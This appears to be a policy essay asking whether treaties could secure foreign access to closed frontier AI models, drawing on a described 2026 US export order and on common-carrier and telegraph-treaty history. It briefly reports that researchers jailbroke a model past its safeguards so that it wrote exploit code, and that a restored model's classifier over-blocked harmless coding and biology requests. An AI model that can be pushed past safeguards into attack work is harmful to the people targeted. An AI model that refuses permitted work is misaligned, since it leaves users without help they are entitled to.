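# Could treaties guarantee countries access to frontier AI? Lessons from telegraph, postal, common-carrier and other access regimes

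## How countries can lose access to frontier AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A few companies, most of them American, build the strongest ones, and people in other countries use them as a remote service. The home state is the state whose law governs the supplier and which can order it to stop serving. A user state is one whose people and institutions depend on a service supplied from abroad. In June 2026 the US government sent a letter to one company, and within hours two of the world's strongest models went offline worldwide.

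Several governments responded by asking Washington for assurances. They wanted some form of access guarantee, meaning a binding promise that users in a country can keep buying a service on stated terms. Could a treaty provide one? Would it protect countries against discriminatory prices as well as against a cutoff, meaning the withdrawal of a service from a country or its nationals? States have made similar promises about telegrams, letters, radio messages, satellite channels and reactor fuel. They kept some and broke others, and that record is the best available evidence of how far countries could rely on a promise about AI.

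### From the developer to the foreign user

An AI model's weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how it responds. Some developers publish the weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then download and run these open-weight models, and nobody can recall the copies. The strongest models are closed-weight, meaning that the developer keeps the weights and runs the model only on machines that it controls or authorises.

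Someone in Lyon or Nairobi who uses a closed model types a request into an app or has a program send it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software call another over the internet. The request goes to a data centre, where the model computes a reply that is sent back to the user, who never holds the model's weights.

Users often get access to a model through a cloud company rather than directly from its developer. Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, sells Claude Fable 5 directly and also through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Amazon's cloud business offers the model in two forms (AWS, 2026). One is Amazon Bedrock, which keeps customers' data on Amazon's infrastructure and lets them choose the region. The other is a platform that Anthropic operates and Amazon bills for. A German bank that picks a Frankfurt data centre can decide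 where its data are stored, but it still depends on two American companies for access to the model.

A country can stockpile oil or vaccines, but it cannot stockpile access to a closed AI model, because the model generates each reply on request. Customers who lose access can keep old replies and any software the model has written for them. To get new replies, they would need the model's weights and the hardware to run them, and developers of closed models do not sell the weights.

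Any of three parties can therefore cut off the service. The developer can close accounts or refuse requests from a country. The cloud company can drop the model from its catalogue or from one region. The home state can order either of them to do so, as happened to Anthropic.

### The June 2026 shutdown

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable was released to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

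On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), it required a separate licence before Anthropic could transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". That covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. US export law calls such a transfer within the country a "deemed export". As an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog explains, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country.

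According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer, including Americans. Its older models kept running. A treaty exemption for French nationals would not have kept Fable running in France that night, because Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were French. An exemption for named customers, or for everyone in a given territory, might have kept it available.

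Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The specific trigger was a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards. Amazon researchers had found it and used it to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same, and in its tests the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws and produced the same demonstration. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, the administration complained that Amazon had raised the alarm and Anthropic had not taken it seriously. None of the foreign countries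 using the models took part in the dispute.

The letter also broke with settled practice. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that Commerce had published advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote use of cloud software was not an export, provided no technology or source code changed hands. Companies relied on those opinions, and the Remote Access Security Act, a bill pending in Congress, would hardly be needed if the department already had the power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, partly on the ground that it exceeded the government's authority. A single letter had thus restricted a service that export law did not seem to cover when foreign customers bought it.

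The US lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes them as a small group of American cybersecurity firms, but *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Semafor, 2026), the first report of Lutnick's letter, counts more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. The letter, which Axios quotes, exempts the entities on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, and does not limit the exemption to cybersecurity firms. Semafor's description fits the letter better and is consistent with Anthropic's reference to "a set of US organizations". A French engineer at a listed American company could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but a French company could not. Lutnick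 kept the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 remained restricted.

On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but foreign members of Project Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5. Sobhan reports that in exchange Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or Anthropic fails to meet its commitments.

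OpenAI faced a milder restriction than Anthropic, without any published order. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI described this as a short-term step towards wider release, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "this isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme under which developers show their strongest models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. A treaty that restrained only formal orders would not cover requests like this one.

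### Four ways to lose access

The June letter is the clearest case of a home-state order. Such an order can take effect in hours, and a supplier that objects, as Anthropic did, may still have to obey.

Suppliers also exclude customers by their own choice. Anthropic already listed some regions, including China, as unsupported. In September 2025 it also barred companies anywhere that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in those regions. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore therefore lost access, even though Anthropic sells to other customers there. A promise of access to "users in a country" is thus ambiguous unless it specifies whether foreign-owned firms count.

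A change in price or quota can shut people out of a service that is still running. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic let subscribers on several of its plans use up to half of their weekly limit on it until 7 July, after which they had to buy credits. The change did not single out any country, but an extra charge that a Californian firm barely notices can put the model beyond the reach of a small firm in a poorer country. A guarantee that covered only the existence of the service would not help that firm.

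A loss of quality is the hardest loss to detect, because the user of a remote model sees only its replies, while the supplier decides which model writes them and how often the safeguards step in. The Fable episode is a partial example. *Fable's return and fallout*, a July 2026 newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that some users found the restored model worse than the original, with basic biology questions blocked and coding more restricted. Anthropic had disclosed part of the cause. Its new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, flagged more harmless coding work than before, and blocked requests went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 with a notice to the user. The loss was therefore not entirely hidden, but Anthropic chose to give that notice. Without one, a foreign customer would have little more than a suspicion that the answers had got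 worse.

### What user states asked for and what they got

The June order came three days before the leaders of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, met at Evian in France. The European Union had a particular grievance because Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the order ended that offer days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

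At the opening dinner, delegates pressed Lutnick on a scheme that would exempt a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. The partners could be countries or companies, according to diplomats cited in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). A scheme for countries would resemble a treaty right, whereas a scheme for companies would be a list of licensed customers that Washington could edit. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, also raised the matter with the heads of the AI companies, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). He argued to the Americans that nobody would buy US AI if they feared that someone could shut it off at any moment. *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026) reports that he expected results within weeks.

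In their joint statement of 17 June, the leaders directed financial and cybersecurity officials to assess how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. A month later, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) listed agreements on sharing data and evaluations, but the trusted-partner programme was still known only from press reports.

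The EU tried a second route, Pax Silica, a US-led initiative among friendly states to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. The Commission signed the declaration on 25 June, while the controls on Fable 5 were still in force (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Before signing, it planned to seek confirmation that the United States would guarantee the EU's access to advanced chips, and noted that the declaration was "not legally binding" (Agence Europe, *EU member states set to authorise Commission to have EU join US*). Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign. On the eve of the signing, he warned that limits on frontier models could harden European opinion by feeding the fear of technology that outsiders can switch on and off (Dinzeo, *EU tech head pitches digital sovereignty as allied interdependence,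 not US break*, 2026).

*Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that Viola's first request was for guarantees of future access to chips and models, and that the EU received none, even informally. The EU did get an informal assurance that its members need not copy US export controls on chips. Reiners thinks the European alarm is overblown. In his view, the June order was a hasty reaction to a jailbreak, made with the only tool available, and a White House bent on coercing its allies has cheaper ways to do it than shutting down its own most profitable companies. That is a fair point about motive, but a hospital or bank loses the service whatever the reason. Reiners also claims that US controls on frontier models have only tightened since the G7 summit, which is hard to reconcile with the lifting of the order on 30 June.

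In August, Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*, described a leaked State Department letter warning 35 countries that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives. By November, the United States wanted to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact. EU governments objected to the proposal's vague definitions and the risk to their regulatory autonomy, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026).

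On 15 November the State Department announced that the United States had signed the resulting San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. According to PTI's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), the signatories agreed to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared endeavour. *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, reports that Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to follow that week. It lists five working groups, on innovation policy, the use of AI in key industries, supply-chain cooperation, supply-chain security centres, and the security and resilience of technology. None of them is responsible for keeping American models available to the other signatories.

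## The common carrier's duty to serve without unjust discrimination

National laws restrained powerful suppliers long before states wrote treaties about them. A common carrier is a business that must by law serve everyone who asks and pays, on reasonable terms. Railways, telegraph companies and telephone companies have had that status in the United States, and several American writers now want a similar rule for developers of AI models. If US law already required Anthropic or OpenAI to serve everyone on such terms, a treaty would only have to extend that duty to customers abroad.

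### Five duties

Common-carrier status combines five duties. A carrier must serve people who ask rather than pick its customers. Its rates must be just and reasonable, which limits the price even when everyone pays the same. It must avoid unjust discrimination, which means treating customers in similar circumstances differently in price, quality or access without a reason the law accepts. It must publish its terms so that customers can tell whether they are getting a worse deal than others. And it must not abandon a service without permission.

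English courts have imposed a duty to serve on innkeepers since at least the fourteenth century, according to Ramzanali and Rajan's *AI Neutrality* (2026). Chief Justice John Holt described the duty in his 1701 dissent in *Lane v. Cotton*. A traveller could sue an innkeeper who refused them a room when one was vacant, and a merchant could sue a carrier who turned away goods when the wagon had space, but not when it was full.

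After decades of public demand, the U.S. Congress passed a law in 1887 that made railways the first industry under federal regulation, according to the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)*. Under the U.S. Congress' *Interstate Commerce Act*, a railway discriminated unjustly if it charged one customer more than another for a "like and contemporaneous service" in "substantially similar circumstances and conditions". It also could not give an undue preference to any person, company, place or type of traffic. Railways had to display their rates in large type at every station and give ten days' notice of an increase, though they could cut rates at once. An overcharged customer could sue for damages and legal fees, or complain to the new Interstate Commerce Commission.

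States made similar rules for the telegraph. In *Western Union Telegraph Co. v. James* (1896), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Georgia law that made telegraph companies accept and deliver messages or pay a $100 penalty, even when the message came from outside the state.

The Communications Act of 1934, now in *Title 47* of the U.S. Code, brought the duties together for communication by wire and radio. Under section 201, a carrier must provide service "upon reasonable request", and its charges and practices must be just and reasonable. It may still charge different rates for different classes of message, such as day, night, press and government. Section 202 prohibits unjust discrimination between customers of a like service, and section 203 requires carriers to publish their charges.

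Under Section 214, a carrier may not "discontinue, reduce, or impair service to a community" until the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the Act, certifies that this will not harm the public convenience and necessity. Congress added that clause only in 1943, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. A similar rule for AI would cover replacing a model with a weaker one as well as shutting it down, since a weaker model would also impair the service. It would protect foreigners less. When a service reaches foreign points, the FCC must notify the secretary of state, who has a right to be heard, but the section gives foreign governments no such right.

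### When a difference is unjust

In 1891 the publisher of the *Lincoln Daily Call*, a Nebraska newspaper, sued Western Union. The *Call* and its local rival, the *Nebraska State Journal*, both received Associated Press reports over the company's wires. The *Call* paid $5 per 100 words and the *Journal* paid $1.50.

The *Call* won at trial, but the Nebraska Supreme Court overturned the verdict. The court reasoned that a telegraph company could fairly charge less to customers who were cheaper or easier to serve. A customer who was charged more in such a case had to produce evidence that the price gap was out of proportion to the difference in cost or ease of service. The *Call* did so at a second trial, where the jury could award it only the unreasonable part of the price gap.

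Western Union then argued that no law limited its charges for messages that crossed state lines, because Nebraska could not regulate them and Congress had made no rule about them. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Western Union v. Call Publishing* (1901). Justice David Brewer called the idea "startling" and held that the common law, the judge-made rules the states shared, applied to interstate business unless Congress changed it. Carriers could charge different prices only if they provided different services, and the difference in price had to bear a reasonable relation to the size of the difference in service.

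An AI developer could satisfy that test while charging more for faster replies or less for bulk orders. A foreign customer would find it harder to gather evidence of unjust discrimination. The *Call* could compare itself with a newspaper in the same city that bought the same reports. A hospital in Nairobi would have to find out what a hospital in Boston pays for the same model and what each costs to serve, and large customers often negotiate prices in private.

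The customer also needs some law to invoke. Where neither Nebraska law nor an act of Congress applied, Brewer could use rules that American courts already shared. No comparable body of law obliges a company in one country to serve customers in another, so a treaty would have to create the duty as well as define it.

### Customers who are also competitors

Nineteenth-century express companies carried parcels, money and perishable goods on passenger trains, using their own messengers and space rented from the railways. In 1880 three railways gave notice that they were ending these arrangements, and at least one of them wanted the business for itself. The Memphis and Little Rock gave the Southern Express Company twelve days' notice. The express companies sued, and the lower courts ordered the railways to give them the same facilities that the railways gave themselves.

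The U.S. Supreme Court reversed those orders in 1886 in the *Express Cases*. Chief Justice Morrison Waite stressed that the public would still have an express service. According to the Court's official report of *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway Company v. Southern Express Company*, the Memphis and Little Rock had offered to carry the Southern's parcels on the same terms as any other shipper's. But no railway had ever offered to be "a common carrier of common carriers". Space on a passenger train was limited, and an express company needed a guaranteed share of it under its own control. Either side could end the contracts on notice, so the express companies had accepted the risk of losing them when they invested.

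Waite also objected that the lower courts had written a contract for the parties, including the price. He thought that was a job for legislators, and New Hampshire and Maine already had laws requiring equal facilities for express companies. Justice Samuel Miller, dissenting, complained that the ruling left the whole express business at the mercy of the railways. He would have required equal terms for every established express company and dealt with overcrowding if it occurred.

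Congress largely kept Waite's limit in 1887. Railways had to exchange traffic with connecting lines, but they did not have to let a competitor use their tracks or terminals. The Communications Act went further by allowing the FCC, after a hearing, to order one carrier to connect its network with another's.

Many people abroad use a frontier model through a local company's product. An Indian firm that sells a legal assistant built on Claude is in much the same position as the Southern Express Company, because its supplier, Anthropic, can launch a competing assistant. Under the 1886 rule, Anthropic could cut the firm off and still meet its duty to the Indian public by selling its own assistant there. A treaty that promised access for "the public" would therefore need to specify whether businesses that resell the service or compete with the supplier have the same right.

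### How a company escapes the status

All these duties apply only if the law classes a company as a common carrier. American internet providers have moved in and out of that class because of net neutrality, the principle that a provider should carry all lawful traffic without blocking it, slowing it or selling priority.

The Communications Act, as Congress amended it in 1996, distinguishes telecommunications services, whose providers are common carriers, from information services, whose providers are not. The FCC classed broadband as a telecommunications service under Democratic majorities in 2015 and 2024, and as an information service under a Republican majority in 2017. Courts upheld both the 2015 decision and the 2017 reversal because they then accepted any reasonable agency reading of an unclear statute.

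The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024. On 2 January 2025 the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals, reading the statute for itself, held that broadband is an information service and threw out the 2024 rules. Groups that had defended the rules decided in August 2025 not to appeal to the Supreme Court. The ruling leaves the FCC little room to restore the rules by reversing itself again, so a federal rule would probably need an act of Congress. California has its own net neutrality law, which the Ninth Circuit declined to block in 2022.

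The same distinction is a serious obstacle to having the FCC treat AI developers as carriers. The statute's definition of an information service includes a capability for generating, transforming or retrieving information over telecommunications. A chatbot fits that description even better than a broadband connection does.

### When the state orders the carrier to stop

China Telecom Americas, the US subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned company, sold phone and data services in the United States under section 214, which requires carriers to get the FCC's permission to operate as well as to stop service. The FCC issued the group's first international licence in 2001. It can withdraw such a licence to protect the public interest, as the D.C. Circuit explained in *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022).

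In April 2020 the Justice Department and other agencies recommended that the FCC revoke China Telecom Americas' international licences. The company defended itself in writing twice, first when the Commission asked why it should not revoke them and again after it opened full proceedings in December. The FCC's *Order on Revocation and Termination* (November 2021) found that the Chinese government could use the company to intercept, disrupt or misroute American communications. It also found that the company had broken two of the five promises in a 2007 letter to US security agencies, on which the licences depended. The order gave the company sixty days to stop its carrier services.

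The D.C. Circuit rejected China Telecom's argument that the FCC was speculating. The company had not disputed that Beijing ultimately owned it or that it had the technical means to misroute traffic, and the government had evidence of recent Chinese state cyberattacks on American targets. The judges asked only whether the FCC had acted reasonably and on substantial evidence. They also rejected the company's claim to a live hearing, noting that the Communications Act sets no procedure for revoking a licence.

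In December 2021, China Telecom told the FCC that it would keep some services running because they were private carriage, which the order on common carriage did not cover (Tech Newsday, *China Telecom To Continue Services After FCC Revokes Authorization*, 2021). The FCC's chairwoman replied with a letter reminding the company of the 3 January deadline (FCC, 2021).

The FCC has shut out other Chinese carriers too. It refused China Mobile a licence in 2019, as the D.C. Circuit (2023) later recounted. In *China Unicom (Americas) Ops. v. FCC* (2024), the Ninth Circuit upheld a revocation much like China Telecom's by two votes to one, even though the Supreme Court had told courts six months earlier to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law.

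In these cases the United States expelled foreign suppliers from its own market, whereas in June 2026 it stopped an American supplier from serving foreigners. The carrier's legal position would be much the same in both, because its duty to serve comes from a country's law and is no defence when that country lawfully orders it to stop. Common-carrier status would probably not have let Anthropic keep Fable 5 running despite the commerce secretary's letter.

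China Telecom got a slower and more careful process than Anthropic. The FCC issued its order nineteen months after the agencies' recommendation, and the company had two chances to respond in writing, two months to wind down and court review of the result. Anthropic had about 90 minutes. With as much warning as China Telecom had, a hospital or bank abroad could have time to move to another model. But the FCC largely chose this procedure itself, so a treaty meant to guarantee notice and reasons would have to require the home state to provide them.

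### A neutrality rule for AI models

Ramzanali and Rajan of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy research group, have made the most detailed proposal to bring these ideas to AI. They would bar developers that sell API access to their models from discriminating unjustly among "similarly situated" customers in access, speed, price or quality. A developer could still charge more for faster service, as long as it sold each tier on equal terms.

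The main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose AI tool for writing software relied heavily on Claude. By April 2025 it had annualised revenue of $100 million, and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for about $3 billion. The press reported a deal in early May. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf that its access to Claude 3 Sonnet models would end within five days. A spokesperson said Anthropic was prioritising "sustainable partnerships" when allocating capacity. Two days after the notice, Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan told a conference that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Some users left Windsurf for its competitors. OpenAI never completed the purchase. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and Cognition bought the rest of the company.

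Ramzanali and Rajan see a second motive, because Anthropic had its own coding tool, Claude Code. The case closely resembles that of the railways that took over the express business, including the short notice. They argue that a neutrality law would have prevented the cutoff, but that depends on the meaning of "similarly situated", which they leave undefined. Anthropic could have argued that a customer about to join its chief competitor was in a different situation from the rest.

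The question has come up again with Cursor, another coding tool built on other companies' models. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, warned that SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, was likely to buy Cursor. SpaceX has since bought it and renamed it Grok Build, according to DevOps.com's *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build* (2026). If neutrality protects customers regardless of who owns them, Anthropic would have to sell Claude on ordinary terms for use in a direct competitor's product.

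Ramzanali and Rajan's draft statute adapts its general rule from section 202 of the Communications Act. The rule covers price, rate limits, reliability and which versions of a model a customer can use. It also applies to the developer's own products and to companies it has invested in, so a developer could not give its own coding tool a faster connection. Other clauses prohibit developers from bundling a model with unrelated products, charging customers for switching to another model or using a customer's confidential data to build a competing product. Developers would have to publish their prices and their policies on quality and on refusing service.

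The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI* describes the rule as relatively light-touch, and the rule does omit two of the carrier's duties. A developer would have to charge like customers the same price, but that price would not have to be reasonable, so the developer could raise it for everyone. The developer could also withdraw a model from everyone without asking permission. Anthropic's response to the June letter, which was to switch off two models for Americans and foreigners alike, would have complied with the rule.

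The grounds for refusal are broad. A developer need not serve a company controlled by a "foreign adversary". The law that Ramzanali and Rajan cite for that term counts a company as controlled once owners from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea hold a fifth of it, which is stricter than Anthropic's majority-ownership rule. A developer also need not serve anyone on a US sanctions or export-control list, or anyone the government has identified as a national security, intelligence or law-enforcement risk. It may comply with any law, regulation or court order. The last exemption, which concerns fraud, malicious use and security incidents, is misworded. Read literally, it relieves developers of any obligation to protect against these things, but Ramzanali and Rajan clearly mean that the law should not stop developers from protecting against them.

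They consider four ways to introduce the rule: an act of Congress, a regulation by the Federal Trade Commission (the US competition and consumer agency), a remedy in antitrust lawsuits, and voluntary adoption by the companies. They prefer an act of Congress. They cite the FCC's 2024 net neutrality order as a precedent, although the Sixth Circuit had struck it down a year before they published. That ruling supports their preference for a statute.

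### Objections and replies

A telegraph company carried other people's words, but an AI model writes the reply itself, and its developer has to refuse some requests, such as help with attacking a power grid. Ramzanali and Rajan accept that developers need to refuse dangerous customers and limit abusive traffic, and they rely on the exemptions to allow this. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) likewise recommends open access to models and computing power "subject to national security and safety protections".

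These replies leave the developer as the first judge of what is dangerous. The draft requires good faith when a developer claims to be complying with the law, but not when it invokes security. The restricted release of Claude Mythos 5 to selected organisations would be a hard case. A French bank outside the programme could argue that it was in the same position as an American bank inside it, and Anthropic could answer that it had vetted only the American bank. A court would then have to review a security decision with little evidence beyond the developer's own account.

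Holt would have recognised the problem of limited capacity. Every reply uses computing power, so a developer that has run out cannot serve everyone who asks. Ramzanali and Rajan would let developers sell different tiers but forbid them to favour their own products or affiliates when supply is short. They cite a Federal Trade Commission finding that a large cloud company pushed a start-up down the queue for scarce chips to serve an AI developer with which it had a partnership.

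Their rule is less helpful to a country as a whole. A developer could sell its scarce capacity in expensive tiers that few firms in poorer countries can afford, while still treating all buyers of each tier alike. If it put American customers first, foreign customers would have to rely on the general ban and prove that they were similarly situated to American ones.

Some investors doubt that the rule is needed, because the leading developer changes often. OpenAI received half of the spending on model APIs at the end of 2023 and 27 per cent in 2025, when Anthropic led with 40 per cent, according to estimates by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that a "serial monopoly", in which one company after another dominates for a few months, can still do lasting damage to businesses that depend on it. Customers in user states who switch between the three companies with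 the largest shares also remain exposed to the same home state, because all three are American.

The proposal was designed for American customers. The case for it rests on American competitiveness, and its aim is to protect start-ups from their suppliers. A user state could itself impose a similar duty on companies that sell in its market. Ramzanali and Wheeler point out that the EU's Digital Markets Act already prohibits large platforms from favouring their own products, though the European Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI. A European rule of that kind could restrain Anthropic's commercial choices in Europe, but Anthropic would still have to obey an order from Washington.

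The American draft might also give foreign companies some protection. Ramzanali and Rajan take their definition of a "person" from the Clayton Act, a US antitrust law, and that definition includes companies formed under foreign law. A French software company could therefore argue that Anthropic may not charge it more than a similar American one. It would lose that protection if the Commerce Department put it on an export-control list. The exemption for obeying the law would also cover compliance with an order like the June letter, which applied to all foreigners.

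## The telegraph union's right to correspond and right to suspend

A common carrier's duties come from national law, so the government that imposes them can override them, whereas a treaty binds the government itself. In 1865 twenty states signed a telegraph treaty in Paris that recognised everyone's right to send telegrams abroad but let each government stop a single telegram or suspend the whole service.

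### Telegrams before 1865

European governments built their telegraph networks separately in the 1840s and 1850s. At first a line usually ended at the frontier, where a clerk wrote out each message and handed it to a clerk on the other side to send over the neighbour's wires. Neighbouring states then signed treaties to join their lines. By 1858 two larger agreements, the Brussels and Berne conventions, covered much of the continent.

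Prices were still complicated because they rose with the number of zones a message crossed, and each country on the route added its own charge. France had begun to replace the zones with single rates in agreements with individual neighbours. According to *International Telegraph Conference Paris, 1865* (1965), an anniversary article in the union's journal, France then proposed a conference to do the same for all of Europe. Russia attended only on condition that it could depart from the single rate, because its territory was large and its population scattered.

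### What the states promised

In the *Convention télégraphique internationale de Paris*, signed on 17 May 1865, the states recognised the right of "all persons" to correspond by international telegraph (Article 4) and undertook to keep messages secret and send them properly (Article 5). But they refused all liability for the service (Article 6). A merchant whose telegram never went out could recover what it cost under Article 46, but not the value of a lost sale.

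Everyone had the right to correspond, but telegraph offices sent government messages first, then the telegraph administrations' own, then private ones. Within each class, they sent messages in order of arrival.

Much of the treaty set common rules so that the networks could work together and carry telegrams across the continent. The states set aside wires for international traffic, adopted the Morse apparatus and promised continuous service between important cities as far as possible. Neighbouring states kept accounts with each other and settled the balance every quarter. Other states could join on request.

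Article 30 set a single rate for all telegrams sent by the same route between two states. A telegram from Brussels to Marseille cost the same as one from Brussels to Lille, though a state could divide its territory into two rate zones. The basic rate covered twenty words, and each additional ten words, or part of ten, added half the basic rate.

That price still included each country's charge. Under Article 31, the governments at both ends and along the route agreed on the rate together, and tables attached to the treaty listed each state's share. Customers gained a published price that could change only after at least a month's notice. By contrast, when Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic's subscribers had one week before they had to buy credits to keep using it.

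### Two powers to stop the service

Under Article 19, a state could stop any private telegram that appeared dangerous to its security or was contrary to its laws, public order or morals, but it had to tell the sender immediately. Telegraph offices at either end or along the route made the decision. The central telegraph administration heard appeals, and its ruling was final.

Under Article 20, a government that judged it necessary could suspend the international service indefinitely, either entirely or only on certain lines or for certain kinds of message. It only had to inform the other governments immediately.

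Article 20 was a suspension clause, which lets a state stop a service it has promised, usually on notice. This one was very broad, because the government did not have to give a reason, warn anyone beforehand, set an end date or pay compensation, and no outside body could review its judgement. If a treaty on AI had contained the same clause in June 2026, the United States could still have taken Fable 5 offline worldwide, though it would have had to tell the other governments promptly.

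Article 19's duty to notify the sender would have more practical value for AI. A treaty could require the notices that Anthropic chose to send when it diverted Fable 5 requests to a weaker model.

These powers help explain why so many governments could agree to a universal right. A state that recognised the right gave up no control over its own wires. In peacetime, each state also had a practical reason not to abuse that control, because its citizens' telegrams crossed other countries' territory. This restraint depended on states needing one another's lines.

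### Companies and countries outside the treaty

France did not invite Britain to the Paris conference because private companies ran Britain's telegraphs, and the French foreign minister expected the companies to adopt the common system anyway. Britain joined in 1871, after the Post Office took over the inland telegraph companies, but its long submarine cables stayed in private hands. The United States, whose telegraphs were also private, never joined the telegraph convention. It came in only when a conference in Madrid merged the telegraph and radio treaties in 1932.

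The states that signed the Paris Convention had little control over private telegraph companies. In Article 61, they promised to impose its rules on the companies they licensed, but only "as far as possible". A company that refused stayed outside the common tariff, which was a weak threat to any company that owned the only cable to a distant port.

In 1908 British firms owned 56.2 per cent of the world's submarine cable network, American firms 19.5 per cent and French firms 9.4 per cent, according to *Radio Versus Cable*, a chapter the historian Daniel Headrick based on his book *The Invisible Weapon* (1991). Britain's share of commercial traffic was smaller, because two American companies owned the busiest Atlantic cables. Its strategic share was larger, because many foreign cables passed through Britain or its colonies, and the dominant British group, the Eastern and Associated companies,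 controlled both the Danish firm that ran the land lines across Russia to China and the American company with the Pacific cable.

The British government's contracts with the cable companies provided for emergencies. Under the Treasury's 1879 contract for the South African cable, the government could take possession of the cables and stations in case of "war, rebellion, or other emergency". Some agreements also entitled the company to compensation for lost profit, with disputes over the amount going to arbitration, but its foreign customers had no such claim.

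### Censorship during the South African War

Britain used that position after it went to war with the two Boer republics, the Transvaal and the Orange Free State, in October 1899. On 2 February 1900 a member of Parliament asked whether the government was censoring telegrams from England to Africa. According to Hansard (1900), the official record of debates, Robert Hanbury, the Treasury minister who answered for the Post Office, replied that Britain had issued notices under Article 8 of the 1875 St Petersburg telegraph convention. That article was the successor to Article 20 of the Paris treaty.

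The notices suspended all telegrams in code or cipher to and from a long list of territories and required the rest to pass a censor at Aden or Cape Town. The list included German East Africa, the French colony of Madagascar, and Portuguese Mozambique with its port at Delagoa Bay, as well as the two enemy republics and Britain's own colonies. Britain had a military reason to watch Delagoa Bay, because a railway connected it to the Transvaal. But a German trader in Dar es Salaam with no part in the war also lost the use of code. Firms used codes to keep their business private and to save money, since they paid for overseas telegrams by the word.

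This was the guarantee's first serious test. Britain gave the notice the treaty required and then did what the treaty allowed, so France and Germany had a grievance even though Britain had not breached the treaty. Their colonies were in a similar position to today's user states because they depended on a foreign company whose government could read, delay or stop the traffic.

### The cutting of Germany's cables

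A second treaty, the 1884 Convention for the Protection of Submarine Telegraph Cables, dealt with physical damage to cables. Its parties, which included Britain, France, Germany and the United States, agreed to punish anyone who broke or damaged a cable on the high seas deliberately or through culpable negligence. Under Article 15, however, the convention did not restrict belligerents' freedom of action.

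Well before 1914, the British government's legal advisers concluded that a state at war could cut a cable carrying its enemy's messages, either on the high seas or in the enemy's waters. They applied this equally to cables between two enemy stations and cables between an enemy and a neutral country.

On 5 August 1914, hours after Britain declared war, a British cable ship cut Germany's cables in the English Channel, including those that crossed the Atlantic. Neutral Americans lost their direct cable connection with Germany. Neither telegraph treaty protected Germany or gave the Americans a remedy.

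Germany then had to use wireless or other countries' cables. In January 1917 its foreign secretary, Arthur Zimmermann, proposed an alliance to Mexico in a telegram that travelled partly over American diplomatic lines through London. Using another country's network exposed the message to British codebreakers, who read it, and the telegram's publication helped bring the United States into the war.

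### What France and Germany built instead

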